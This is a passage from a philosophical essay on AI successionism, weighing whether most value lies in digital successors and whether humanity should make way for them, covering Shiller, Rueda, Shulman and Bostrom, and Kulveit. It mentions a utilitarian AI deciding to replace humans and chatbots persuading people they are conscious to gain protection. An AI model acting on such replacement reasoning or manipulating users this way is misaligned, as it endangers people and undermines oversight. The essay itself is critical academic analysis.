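where W is the sum of everyone's welfare and *f* always rises but never passes an upper limit. Such a view fits a common intuition. The essay describes a utopia of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. It suggests that no better future could be worth a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction when one could have this utopia for certain.

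How much value the successors add then depends on how much welfare it takes to approach the ceiling. Take *f*(W) = W/(W + K), which reaches half its maximum when W equals K, and let each life contribute one unit of welfare. If K is 10¹², the ancestors bring the value of history to 9 per cent of the maximum, and the successors add the other 91. If K is 10¹⁰, the ancestors bring it to 91 per cent and the successors add 9. These figures count lives in order of birth. If we counted the successors first, they would bring the value almost to the ceiling, and the ancestors would add practically nothing in either case. So on a bounded view there is no single figure for the share of value that lies in the successors.

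*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the bounded view, partly because that view makes the value of what we do today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or alien civilisations. It also points out that a short enough piece of a curve looks straight. If the universe already contains vast numbers of beings, anything our successors add is a short piece of the curve, so the bounded view ranks their possible futures much as the total view would.

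A more radical way to reject the third premise is to refuse to add up different people's benefits at all. On a non-aggregative view, we compare people's claims one at a time, so no number of cured headaches could outweigh a single death, and a total such as 10³⁰ carries no weight. Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their case is compatible with a wide range of moral views, but Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that it conflicts with non-aggregative views and with views that permit adding only in some cases.

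### If the machines might feel nothing

Most people would first question the premise that successors can have welfare. If you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that digital minds can have it, the expected number of successor life-equivalents falls from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸, and the ancestors' share of the expected total rises from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁷. Your credence would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁹ to make the two sides equal, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence about consciousness. Even if every life in Newberry's published cautious figure of 10²⁸ were digital, a 1 per cent chance of welfare would leave 10²⁶ expected lives, and the ancestors' share would be only 10⁻¹⁵.

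This arithmetic is right but easy to misread. Roughly speaking, either all the machines can be sentient or none can, so a 1 per cent credence in machine sentience doesn't mean that one machine in a hundred is sentient. If all the successors are digital, there is a 99 per cent chance that they have no welfare and that the ancestors had all the welfare there would ever be. Someone with this credence should say that most value *probably* lies in the ancestors, even though most *expected* value lies in the successors, because calculating the expected value involves multiplying a small probability by a vast number.

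It isn't settled that welfare requires consciousness, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Mogensen set out an argument that it may not. On one influential theory, a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. Anything with desires can therefore benefit, and anything that can benefit deserves some moral concern. If a being without conscious experience could have desires, it would have welfare too.

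Whether a machine could have desires without being conscious depends on what a desire is. If wanting something is just being motivated to bring it about, machines can easily have desires, but on a mainstream view so can companies such as Microsoft. This account also implies that you can't willingly go to a dull meeting without wanting to attend it. Mogensen thinks the desires that matter for welfare have some positive emotion behind them. He then asks whether emotions need to be conscious. A driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour might concentrate so completely on the car that he only notices afterwards that he was terrified and had been screaming. Mogensen doesn't regard this as proof that emotions can be unconscious, and Qureshi raised the worry that a driver who is normally conscious may be a poor guide to a machine that never is.

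He also denies that consciousness is enough. He borrows the example of a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no pleasure, pain or wishes, and he doubts that it has any claim on us. If the successors were 10³⁰ such creatures, they would be conscious but add nothing to total welfare.

Some successors might matter without having welfare. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans" who think and plan as we do but never feel pleasure or pain, and Mogensen shares his intuition that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. Mogensen suggests that killing them might be wrong because they can direct their own lives, which would give others a reason not to interfere with them, though not necessarily a reason to help them. The argument from numbers would therefore leave out a civilisation of Vulcans, even if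 they matter, because it counts only beings who can be better or worse off.

Two of his other suggestions make it hard to put a figure on digital welfare. One is that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given machine is conscious, just as it may be unsettled whether our word for a shape we have seen on a distant mountain applies to a robot deer. It is then unclear what a 1 per cent credence in the machine's consciousness would mean. The other is that nobody knows how to count digital minds. Different running copies of a model, possibly in different parts of the world, can handle different parts of one conversation. If a thousand copies made up one mind, an estimate that counted each copy would be a thousand times too high. Correcting an error of that size would still leave the successors far ahead.

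### Tiny chances of enormous value

A more general worry concerns letting a small credence in a vast value decide the matter. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

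Every swap looked like a good deal, and yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if it recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough gain.
- It is timid if it sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
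- It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The total view combined with expected value is reckless about creating good lives. It puts no ceiling on the value of lives, so enough of them can make up for any low probability. A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. Someone who accepts this reasoning would have to rank even the faintest possibility of infinitely many happy beings, however they came about, above a guaranteed 10³⁰ successors.

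A timid theory avoids this, most naturally by putting an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas think it does badly in other cases. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. You can change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one in every hundred wins gives a consolation prize of only 999. That is surely an improvement. A second change raises the main prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the consolation prize to 998, which is better again. After a thousand such steps, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no consolation prize. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, although every step looked like an improvement.

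A timid theory can also make our choices depend, strangely, on distant galaxies we can't affect. Suppose another galaxy may or may not fill up with happy people, regardless of what we do. One option gives us a tiny chance of creating some happy people here, but only if that galaxy stays empty. Another gives us a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many, but only if it fills up. A timid theory may not favour the second option, even though it looks overwhelmingly better, because if the other galaxy fills up, the value of the universe is already close to its limit.

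Ignoring very small probabilities can leave nothing to consider, because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by giving only tie-breaking weight to the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but they find that this produces an especially implausible kind of timidity. They don't examine giving up transitivity in depth, though they acknowledge that their arguments could support it. Without transitivity, one could prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before and still prefer the first to the last, which makes it hard to say which ticket to take.

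A 1 per cent credence in digital sentience isn't a tiny probability in this sense, since people insure their houses against less likely events. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a thousand would still have to count it. But the successors' future also depends on spreading beyond the Solar System and on the risk of extinction falling and staying low. If each of these also has a 1 per cent chance, and all three are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million, and the same person would ignore that future entirely. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and nobody has given a principled reason for choosing one threshold over another.

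The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). Humans made decisions without formal decision theory for nearly all of their history. If the theory leads to paradox when values are huge, he thinks we can rationally stop using it there. This is sensible advice for a person facing the devil, but here it takes an argument away from both sides. Without expected values, we can't conclude that most value lies in successors who probably feel nothing, and we can't put a number on how much they should count.

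### Would the future be good or bad?

The last premise is that the average successor has positive welfare. If the average is negative, the same arithmetic implies that nearly all the *disvalue* in history lies in the successors. The average can be negative even if most successors have good lives. If 99 per cent have lives worth +1 and 1 per cent have lives worth −100, the total is slightly below zero.

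Mogensen discussed several arguments that would make extinction look desirable, the most common of which concerns animals. People farm vast numbers of them in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living, and if this continued for long enough, the suffering might outweigh whatever good humans get from existing. He replied that the farming may not continue, since people abolished slavery quite suddenly after practising it for most of history. He also questioned the principle that enough bad lives, however mildly bad, outweigh any number of good ones. If some human lives are so good that no number of barely good lives could match them, then perhaps no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them either. He warned that this conclusion is suspiciously convenient for humans.

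A more theoretical argument starts from negative utilitarianism, which implies that it would be best for all sentient life to end painlessly as soon as possible. A less sweeping view, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, holds that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it. Many readers have this reaction to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a splendid city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen has shown that a few plausible assumptions lead to the same view. One of them is that a smaller number of people in constant agony is worse than any number of people who hear an irritating buzz now and then. Rejecting the view means giving up at least one of these assumptions.

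One could also accept the view but set the threshold at suffering so severe that nobody will ever experience it. This is easier to defend if few people are still to come. With 10³⁰ successors, even a one in 10²⁰ chance for each would mean ten billion lives below the threshold. Mogensen also observed that AIs might have a much greater capacity than humans for both suffering and wellbeing, so they might suffer more severely than any animal could. He concluded that extinction would still be very bad, but that these arguments should make people somewhat less certain of it.

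Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue for optimism. They first imagine the present world, with its people, farm animals and wild animals, spread across space. They find this inconclusive, because the result in their model is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons and negative if they use the square root of that number. An insect with 100,000 neurons has roughly a millionth as many as a human, but with the square root it counts for a thousandth as much as a human, which is enough for miserable insects to outweigh contented people.

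So they compare what powerful future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection. The two sets of preferences may be parallel, meaning that future agents value what we would value, orthogonal, meaning that they care about things that are neutral to us, or anti-parallel, meaning that they value exactly what we disvalue. Future agents will probably be more intelligent and have more time to think, and reflection should push their preferences towards parallel. Without reflection, their preferences may drift anywhere, but there are so many possible preferences that random drift is far more likely to make them orthogonal to ours than anti-parallel.

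Powerful agents also tend to get what they want. Those with parallel preferences might deliberately create minds in bliss, while only those with anti-parallel preferences, such as sadists, would want to create minds in agony as an end in itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the first group to control far more resources than the second, so they expect deliberate creation to make the future better on balance. They call its value positive on most welfarist views, but not on an overwhelming majority.

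The argument is persuasive about agents' intentions but weaker about the effects of their actions. Factory farming harms chickens, for example, though nobody invented it in order to hurt them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this problem, and they expect that if future agents use sentient programs as tools, the tools could greatly outnumber the agents. *Digital Minds* expects that if people created digital minds on a large scale, they would by default treat them as mere tools on a large scale. It cites a survey in which only about a third of American adults leaned towards making sentient AI systems legal persons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little concern could make a large difference, because a designer who cares even slightly would give a tool a pleasant life if this had no drawbacks. That depends on whether a contented tool works as well as a frightened one, which no one knows.

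Another reply is that the worst lives may be so bad that a few of them outweigh many happy ones. Let *g* be the share of resources used to make happy minds and *b* the share used to make miserable ones, and suppose a unit of resources does *k* times as much harm when used for misery as it does good when used for happiness. The total is positive only if *g* is greater than *kb*. If *g* is 1 per cent and *b* is a thousandth of that, the total is negative only if *k* exceeds 1,000. Humans find it much easier to cause terrible pain than great joy, which suggests a large *k*, but *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an evolutionary explanation for this. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes and can't gain anything comparable as quickly, so evolution made pain the stronger signal. Designed minds needn't share that history, and their joys might be as intense as their miseries.

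The danger is much greater on a bounded view. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if there is a limit to how good the universe can get, there is none to how bad it can get, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. A utopia around one star might nearly reach the upper limit, while a hell could fill all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the worst outcome had a probability of just over one in 10²². The paper presents this as an objection to bounded views, and it is a strong one. It also means that anyone who accepts a limit on value to stop very large numbers from dominating their decisions becomes far more sensitive to very large harms.

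It would help if we could leave the question to people who will know more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value. If humanity survives and later discovers that spreading through space would be a mistake, it can stay at home. They roughly estimate that this option is worth only 0.07 in a model where the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 per cent probability. It is worth so little because successors wise and unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have made good use of it anyway. Staying at home would matter most if malicious or indifferent agents were in control, but they wouldn't choose it.

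## Does it follow that humanity should prefer to be replaced?

Suppose the successors would have good lives, and so many of them that nearly all the value in history would be theirs. It would not follow that humanity should make way for them, because a conclusion about what to do needs more support than a calculation of where the value lies.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should make way for artificial creatures. He starts from this planet's limited resources and how much better such creatures might live on them than we do, rather than from enormous numbers.

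### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Humans will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the vices that afflict humans.
3. If we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
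4. The land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

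He takes the first two premises for granted. On the first, he thinks that if engineers reproduce what neurons do and the resulting creatures act just as we do, it will be hard to deny that they have experiences, though he doesn't claim to prove that artificial minds would be conscious. On the second, he blames human failings on evolution, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, however it felt. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have and are cruel to each other, and an engineer needn't copy any of this.

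He calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle, and defends it by starting from the widely accepted view that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own economic gain. This is so even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision (the non-identity problem).

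One might accept this but argue that harming people is worse than failing to help them, so we don't have to make the future better. Shiller replies that the distinction doesn't work here. In the climate case, we don't make any particular person worse off. We do wrong by choosing a lower level of welfare for whoever comes next, and someone who declines to improve the future does that too. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects in the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything.

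The fifth premise limits his proposal. He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. Anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He deliberately leaves open whether replacement would be an obligation, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

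This premise is weaker than Shiller allows. Many people want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue, and would regard its end as a terrible loss even if they lived out their own lives in comfort. Shiller treats this attachment as an understandable bias. But if people's lives go better when they get what they want, disappointing them harms them, whether or not they can justify the wish. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if such harm is comparatively small.

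### The objections he answers

Some people think our imperfections make our lives better, because achievements mean little without obstacles. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If artificial creatures would benefit from some neurotic insecurity or a risk of failure, their designers could include it.

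Another objection is that we could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch, since nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and we already use much of the Earth's surface to provide them.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who have much the same bodies and goals, and that humans have been disastrous for other species. It might also be unfair to create people with worse lives just for variety. And if the human species has value of its own, a "token number" of people could live on in small communities.

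With this concession, the outcome is coexistence rather than replacement, because a species with a few small communities isn't extinct. Shiller says this is consistent with the spirit of his proposal, but his thesis was that we should engineer the extinction of the human race. His reasons therefore support only giving most of the resources to artificial creatures.

He suggests three replies for readers who dislike his conclusion. They can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one, which he calls very reasonable. They can say that something about humans is irreplaceable, but the only such quality he can think of is being natural, and he considers it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. Or they can hold that we owe little to future generations, which he regards as an extreme view.

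A fourth way to resist the conclusion is to doubt that the project would succeed. He claims in his first two premises that designers will be able to make excellent creatures, but someone deciding whether to have the last human child would need to know that the designers had actually made them.

### A duty of self-extinction?

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), Jon Rueda examines a similar proposal for biological successors. Genetic engineering might change our descendants so much that they could no longer have children with ordinary humans and would count as a new, posthuman species. If their lives would be substantially better than ours, should we aim to bring them about, even if that meant our extinction?

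Rueda begins with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which Shiller also uses. According to this principle, people who are going to have a child should choose the possible child who can expect the best life. Since nearly everyone wants humanity to have descendants of some kind, Rueda applies the principle to the whole species. We would then have a duty to direct human enhancement towards a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than ours. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. If posthumans had twice our average welfare, a smaller population of them could still have more total welfare than humanity would have had. A strictly impartial person would therefore accept human extinction for the sake of that greater welfare, and Rueda says it could be "the ultimate altruistic act".

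He then rejects the principle for three reasons. First, large parts of the population would probably refuse to take part, so the result would be two species living side by side, with the dangers of inequality and domination. Second, generations of humans, and the animals used in experiments, would bear the burdens without ever enjoying the benefits. Third, posthumans might never exist, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.

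The third reason is that we don't know what posthumans would value. Transhumanists often say that a chimpanzee couldn't imagine having human capacities. Rueda objects that if we are equally unable to imagine posthuman capacities, we are in no position to design a good life for posthumans. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their welfare and seek their own extinction in favour of something better. He concludes that self-extinction is not a duty, and that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed even as an act of generosity.

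These reasons don't all apply equally to machines. A company could build digital minds without everyone's cooperation, though voluntary extinction would still need it. The fairness complaint has force if fairness matters in itself, but if we only add up welfare, a few generations' losses are tiny beside even a small chance of 10³⁰ good lives. The doubt about posthuman values is the most serious for Shiller, because he relies on designers to know which traits make a life go well, and they might copy a mistake into every successor they made.

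### From a share of value to a choice

Shiller and Rueda both consider whether the successors' lives would be better than ours. The cruder argument from numbers is that we should prefer a future that belongs to the successors alone, since most value lies in them. This doesn't follow, for several reasons.

About nine in ten of the 10¹¹ people in the ancestors' column are already dead, and nothing we do now can change the lives they had. Nick Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that our effect on the welfare of past people is likely to be small or zero, depending on what welfare is. The ratio of 10⁻¹⁹ therefore mostly compares the successors with people who can't gain or lose anything from the decision. The decision can affect the eight billion humans alive now and any who come later, who could far outnumber everyone in the past if the species survives for long enough.

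The successors' share of value also doesn't tell us which future has more value. Suppose that under coexistence humans would have 10 units of welfare and successors 90, while under replacement there would be no humans and successors would have 60. Replacement would raise the successors' share from 90 to 100 per cent but reduce the total from 100 to 60. In another case, replacement might produce the larger total, so we have to compare the totals.

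The same numbers are also a reason not to replace humans. If humans are such a small part of the future, they need only a small part of its resources, so the successors would give up very little by letting them stay.

### What it costs to keep humans

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They describe several ways digital minds might qualify. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind needs no housing or food. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Its designers might give it more intense pleasures than evolution gave us, or desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars.

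*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list conflates properties of individuals with properties of groups. The definition is about individuals, but fast copying only makes a group large. The difference matters on a non-aggregative view, under which humans should perhaps give way to one being with an immensely better life but not to a trillion who were each mildly content.

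Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian who wants the largest total welfare would conclude that we ought to give them everything and, in Shulman and Bostrom's words, "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They compare three policies, which the table scores by two standards.

| Policy | Total utilitarian standard | Ordinary human standard |
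|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | about 0 | 100% |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | about 0 |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | about 99.99% | 90% or more |

The scores for C are theirs, and the zeros are simplifications. The 99.99 per cent follows if welfare is proportional to resources. The 90 per cent reflects a judgement that 0.01 per cent of an astronomically rich world would satisfy most of what people want, and it depends on how quickly people run out of uses for wealth.

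Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth makes people better off by the same amount, and that policy A would make them ten billion times richer than today, which is ten tenfold steps. Under C they would have a ten-thousandth as much, which is four steps fewer, so C would bring only 60 per cent of the gain. For C to bring 90 per cent, A would have to make people 10⁴⁰ times richer. Suppose instead that there is a best possible human life, and that being 100 times richer than today gets people halfway to it, with smaller and smaller improvements after that. Then C is about 99.99 per cent as good as A. The claim of 90 per cent or more is right if human needs have a limit, or nearly do, and too optimistic otherwise.

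In absolute terms, 0.01 per cent could be a large amount. In Newberry's future of 10³⁰ digital lives around the Sun, that fraction of the computers' energy would support about 20 trillion biological humans per century, nearly 2,000 times the number he allows for Earth.

### When a maximiser should still prefer replacement

Someone who cares only about the total would prefer replacement to Policy C. If humans keep a share *s* of the resources, replacing them can gain at most that share. But even 0.01 per cent of 10³⁰ life-equivalents is 10²⁶, a thousand trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived.

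The maximiser could also be an AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that an extremely powerful utilitarian AI could decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the possibility that pleasure is objectively the only good and that any sufficiently intelligent being would pursue what is objectively good. The paper concludes that if both were true, building a superintelligence would doom us.

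This verdict assumes that the successors turn out equally well in either case. Let *p* be the chance of getting good successors if humans remain, and *q* the chance if the successors replace them. Let V be the value of a future in which good successors have all the resources, and suppose that bad successors are worth nothing. Even if we ignore the value of the humans' own lives, coexistence has the higher expected value when

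*p*(1 − *s*)V > *q*V

which is the same as

(*p* − *q*)/*p* > *s*

V cancels, so the comparison is the same whether the future holds 10²⁰ lives or 10⁵⁰. It depends only on whether replacement lowers the chance of a good successor by a larger proportion than the share humans would keep. With *s* at 0.01 per cent, the preference reverses if replacement lowers that chance by more than one part in ten thousand. If *p* is 50 per cent, for example, coexistence is better when *q* is below 49.995 per cent.

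Humans could also keep much less, such as only the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the successors would otherwise have used all of the Sun's energy, replacement would then be worse whenever it lowered the chance of good successors by more than one part in two billion.

Replacement might lower the chance by that much for several reasons. Humans who expected to be replaced might fight, and the machines that won might not be the best ones. An AI willing to get rid of its makers may have other bad values too. And if the successors had a serious flaw, such as having no experiences at all, humans who were still around might notice and do something about it.

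But humans might also make a good future less likely, by enslaving digital minds or starting a war that destroys both sides. If the chance of a good future is higher without us, a maximiser, who wants only the largest total, has a second reason to prefer replacement, and it could be much stronger than the wish to save 0.01 per cent of the resources. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, so the maximiser's choice depends almost entirely on whether humans would make a good future more or less likely, which the argument from numbers does not address.

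Coexistence also has some option value, since humans who remain can still decide to die out later, whereas extinction is much harder to reverse.

### If one isn't sure about morality

For a strict maximiser, keeping humans is poor insurance against the possibility that machines feel nothing. On Newberry's figures, 20 trillion humans per century would add up to about 5 × 10²⁰ lives over the 2.5 billion years he allows, while the same resources could support 10²⁶ digital lives. In expected value, the human lives are therefore worth keeping for their own sake only if the chance that digital minds have welfare is below about one in 200,000.

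On this calculation, someone who put that chance at 1 per cent would give up the only beings certain to have welfare. In return they would get a 1 per cent chance of making an already enormous future 0.01 per cent larger, and a 99 per cent chance of a universe with nobody left to feel anything. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the calculation.

Moral uncertainty can lead to a different answer. Someone unsure whether to judge by the total utilitarian standard or the ordinary human one could score each policy by both, as in the table, and weight the scores by how likely they think each standard is to be correct. If policy C is 90 per cent as good as A for humans, it comes out best for anyone who gives the total standard a probability between about 9 and 99.99 per cent. If C is only 60 per cent as good, the range is still about 29 to 99.98 per cent, so in either case one would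 have to be almost certain of the total view to prefer giving humans nothing.

A total utilitarian might object that this method puts both standards on the same scale, from 0 to 100 per cent. If we compare lives directly, the 10²⁶ lives at stake on the total view far outweigh anything at stake for eight billion people, and even a low credence in that view would favour replacement. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the answer depends on how one handles the uncertainty. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think that using everything to create super-beneficiaries would probably be best. If neither side can be sure of winning, both also have a practical reason to accept C, because each does better by settling for nearly everything it wants than by gambling on all or nothing.

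### Would the compromise last?

It would be easier for humans and digital minds to agree to share resources than to keep sharing them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that taxes the wealth AI creates and pays everybody a basic income. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves at will, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. In a democracy, the digital minds would also have enough votes to change the rules.

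Avoiding this means restricting how fast digital minds reproduce or giving humans special treatment. Shulman and Bostrom think some restrictions would be fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely regulate human reproduction too, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond. On special treatment, they point out that people already accept the expense of supporting vulnerable minorities, and give as examples the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

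Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and will design later generations to want the same. This raises the question of whether engineering someone's consent in advance is acceptable. Many people would object to doing it to a child. They reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since it has no natural default, and that a mild respect for humans needn't conflict with its other desires.

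This is a real difficulty for coexistence, but it doesn't restore the case for replacement. The danger is that humans will lose their share later, and giving it up at the start wouldn't prevent that. The danger could, however, be a reason not to create super-beneficiaries, as the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued. On a person-affecting view, we have no duty to create them, and once they existed we might owe them everything we have.

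### Is there any hurry?

Someone who accepts all this might still want to hand over quickly, because every year without digital minds around other stars is a year of good lives lost. *Astronomical Waste* estimates the loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom uses an estimate that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once, and each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. He gives this as about 10²⁹ lives per second, though dividing by the three billion seconds in a century gives nearer 3 × 10²⁸. Even if there were only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives per second.

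Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, despite the apparent strength of this argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of a million years loses only a small fraction of the future, whereas a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, 1 per cent of it is ten million years, so reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years. On the same assumption, a ten-year pause loses one part in a hundred million, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by a larger proportion than that.

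The reasoning has the same form as the calculation about sharing, with lost time in place of lost resources. The size of the future cancels out, but its length still matters. If civilisation faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century for ever, as in Thorstad's bleakest case, a ten-year delay would lose about 2 per cent of the expected future. A one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of success would then justify only four or five years of waiting. People who expect a short future therefore have more reason to hurry, but they can't also appeal to the future's enormous size.

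The argument changes if we care only about people who already exist. They can't wait ten million years. In 2003, Bostrom argued that a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, since advanced technology might arrive in time to save people now alive from dying of old age and let them share in what follows. He took this up again in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it they could stay as healthy as a 20-year-old and expect to live another 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, then launching raises life expectancy when

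(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay that makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it can be longer if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He recommends moving quickly to the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might be included in a "moral parliament", where different moral views each have some say. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

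Whether or not one accepts the 97 per cent figure, this argument doesn't support replacement, because all the benefit goes to humans who survive. If machines replace them, nobody gets the 1,400 years. So neither view supports a successionist who wants replacement soon. The total view can support replacement but favours waiting, while the person-affecting view can support haste, but only for the sake of humans.

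### Does it matter why people believe it?

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, offers a psychological explanation for why people find the step from numbers to replacement attractive even though it is so weak. Kulveit treats ideas as things that spread and compete, and argues that some spread because they relieve a tension in people's minds, whether or not they are true.

Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they are speeding it up anyway, although almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. It is sad to think that machines will make one's talents obsolete, and dreadful to think that everybody may die. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism resolves these tensions by treating the machines as our worthy heirs,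 which would make the future good and the people building them heroes.

Kulveit expects the ideology to appeal most to people close to AI development. He thinks it draws on existing attitudes, including contempt for human failings, opposition to racism and speciesism, and the view of AIs as our children. AI systems may also help spread it, since a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious may get more of their attention and protection.

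One commenter objected that almost the same essay could be written about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Another doubted that successionists feel the distress at all. Perhaps they assume that progress is good and never think seriously about the downside. The essay has no measurements that would settle this. Moravec was writing about machine offspring in 1988, long before replacement seemed imminent, which shows that people can arrive at the view without the pressures Kulveit describes. This doesn't refute Kulveit, who quotes Moravec as one of the ideology's sources and is trying to explain why such ideas spread now.

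Even if Kulveit's explanation is right, it doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. Kulveit says he is setting the question of truth aside, although he also calls the view false and dangerous. If AI researchers would come to favour succession whether or not it was a good idea, the fact that many of them favour it is little evidence that it is one. But the explanation doesn't affect Shiller's premises, because he has set them out for anyone to check.

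In an appendix, Kulveit does argue against the view itself. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. He also thinks humanity could become much wiser, individually and collectively, before making any such decision. This fits well with Bostrom's arithmetic, which implies that waiting loses almost none of the value a total utilitarian cares about if the future is long.

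Shiller also offers a psychological explanation, in his case for why people resist replacement. He says that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally hesitate to accept his conclusion, and compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. If both explanations are correct, people have motives to believe in replacement and motives to reject it, so neither side can discredit the other merely by pointing to its motives.

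## Would another species and its machines do as well?

Humanity could die out before building superintelligent machines, in a pandemic or a nuclear war for example. Another species might then reach our current stage of development, build its own superintelligence and spread through the galaxies we could have reached. If its machines used the resources as well as ours would have, human extinction would still be a catastrophe for everyone who died in it, but it would hardly change the total value of the long-run future.

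The heirs could be a species that evolves on Earth after humans, or extraterrestrials who eventually reach this part of the universe. (Superintelligences may also exist somewhere already, and whether humans should defer to them is a separate matter.)

### A later species on Earth

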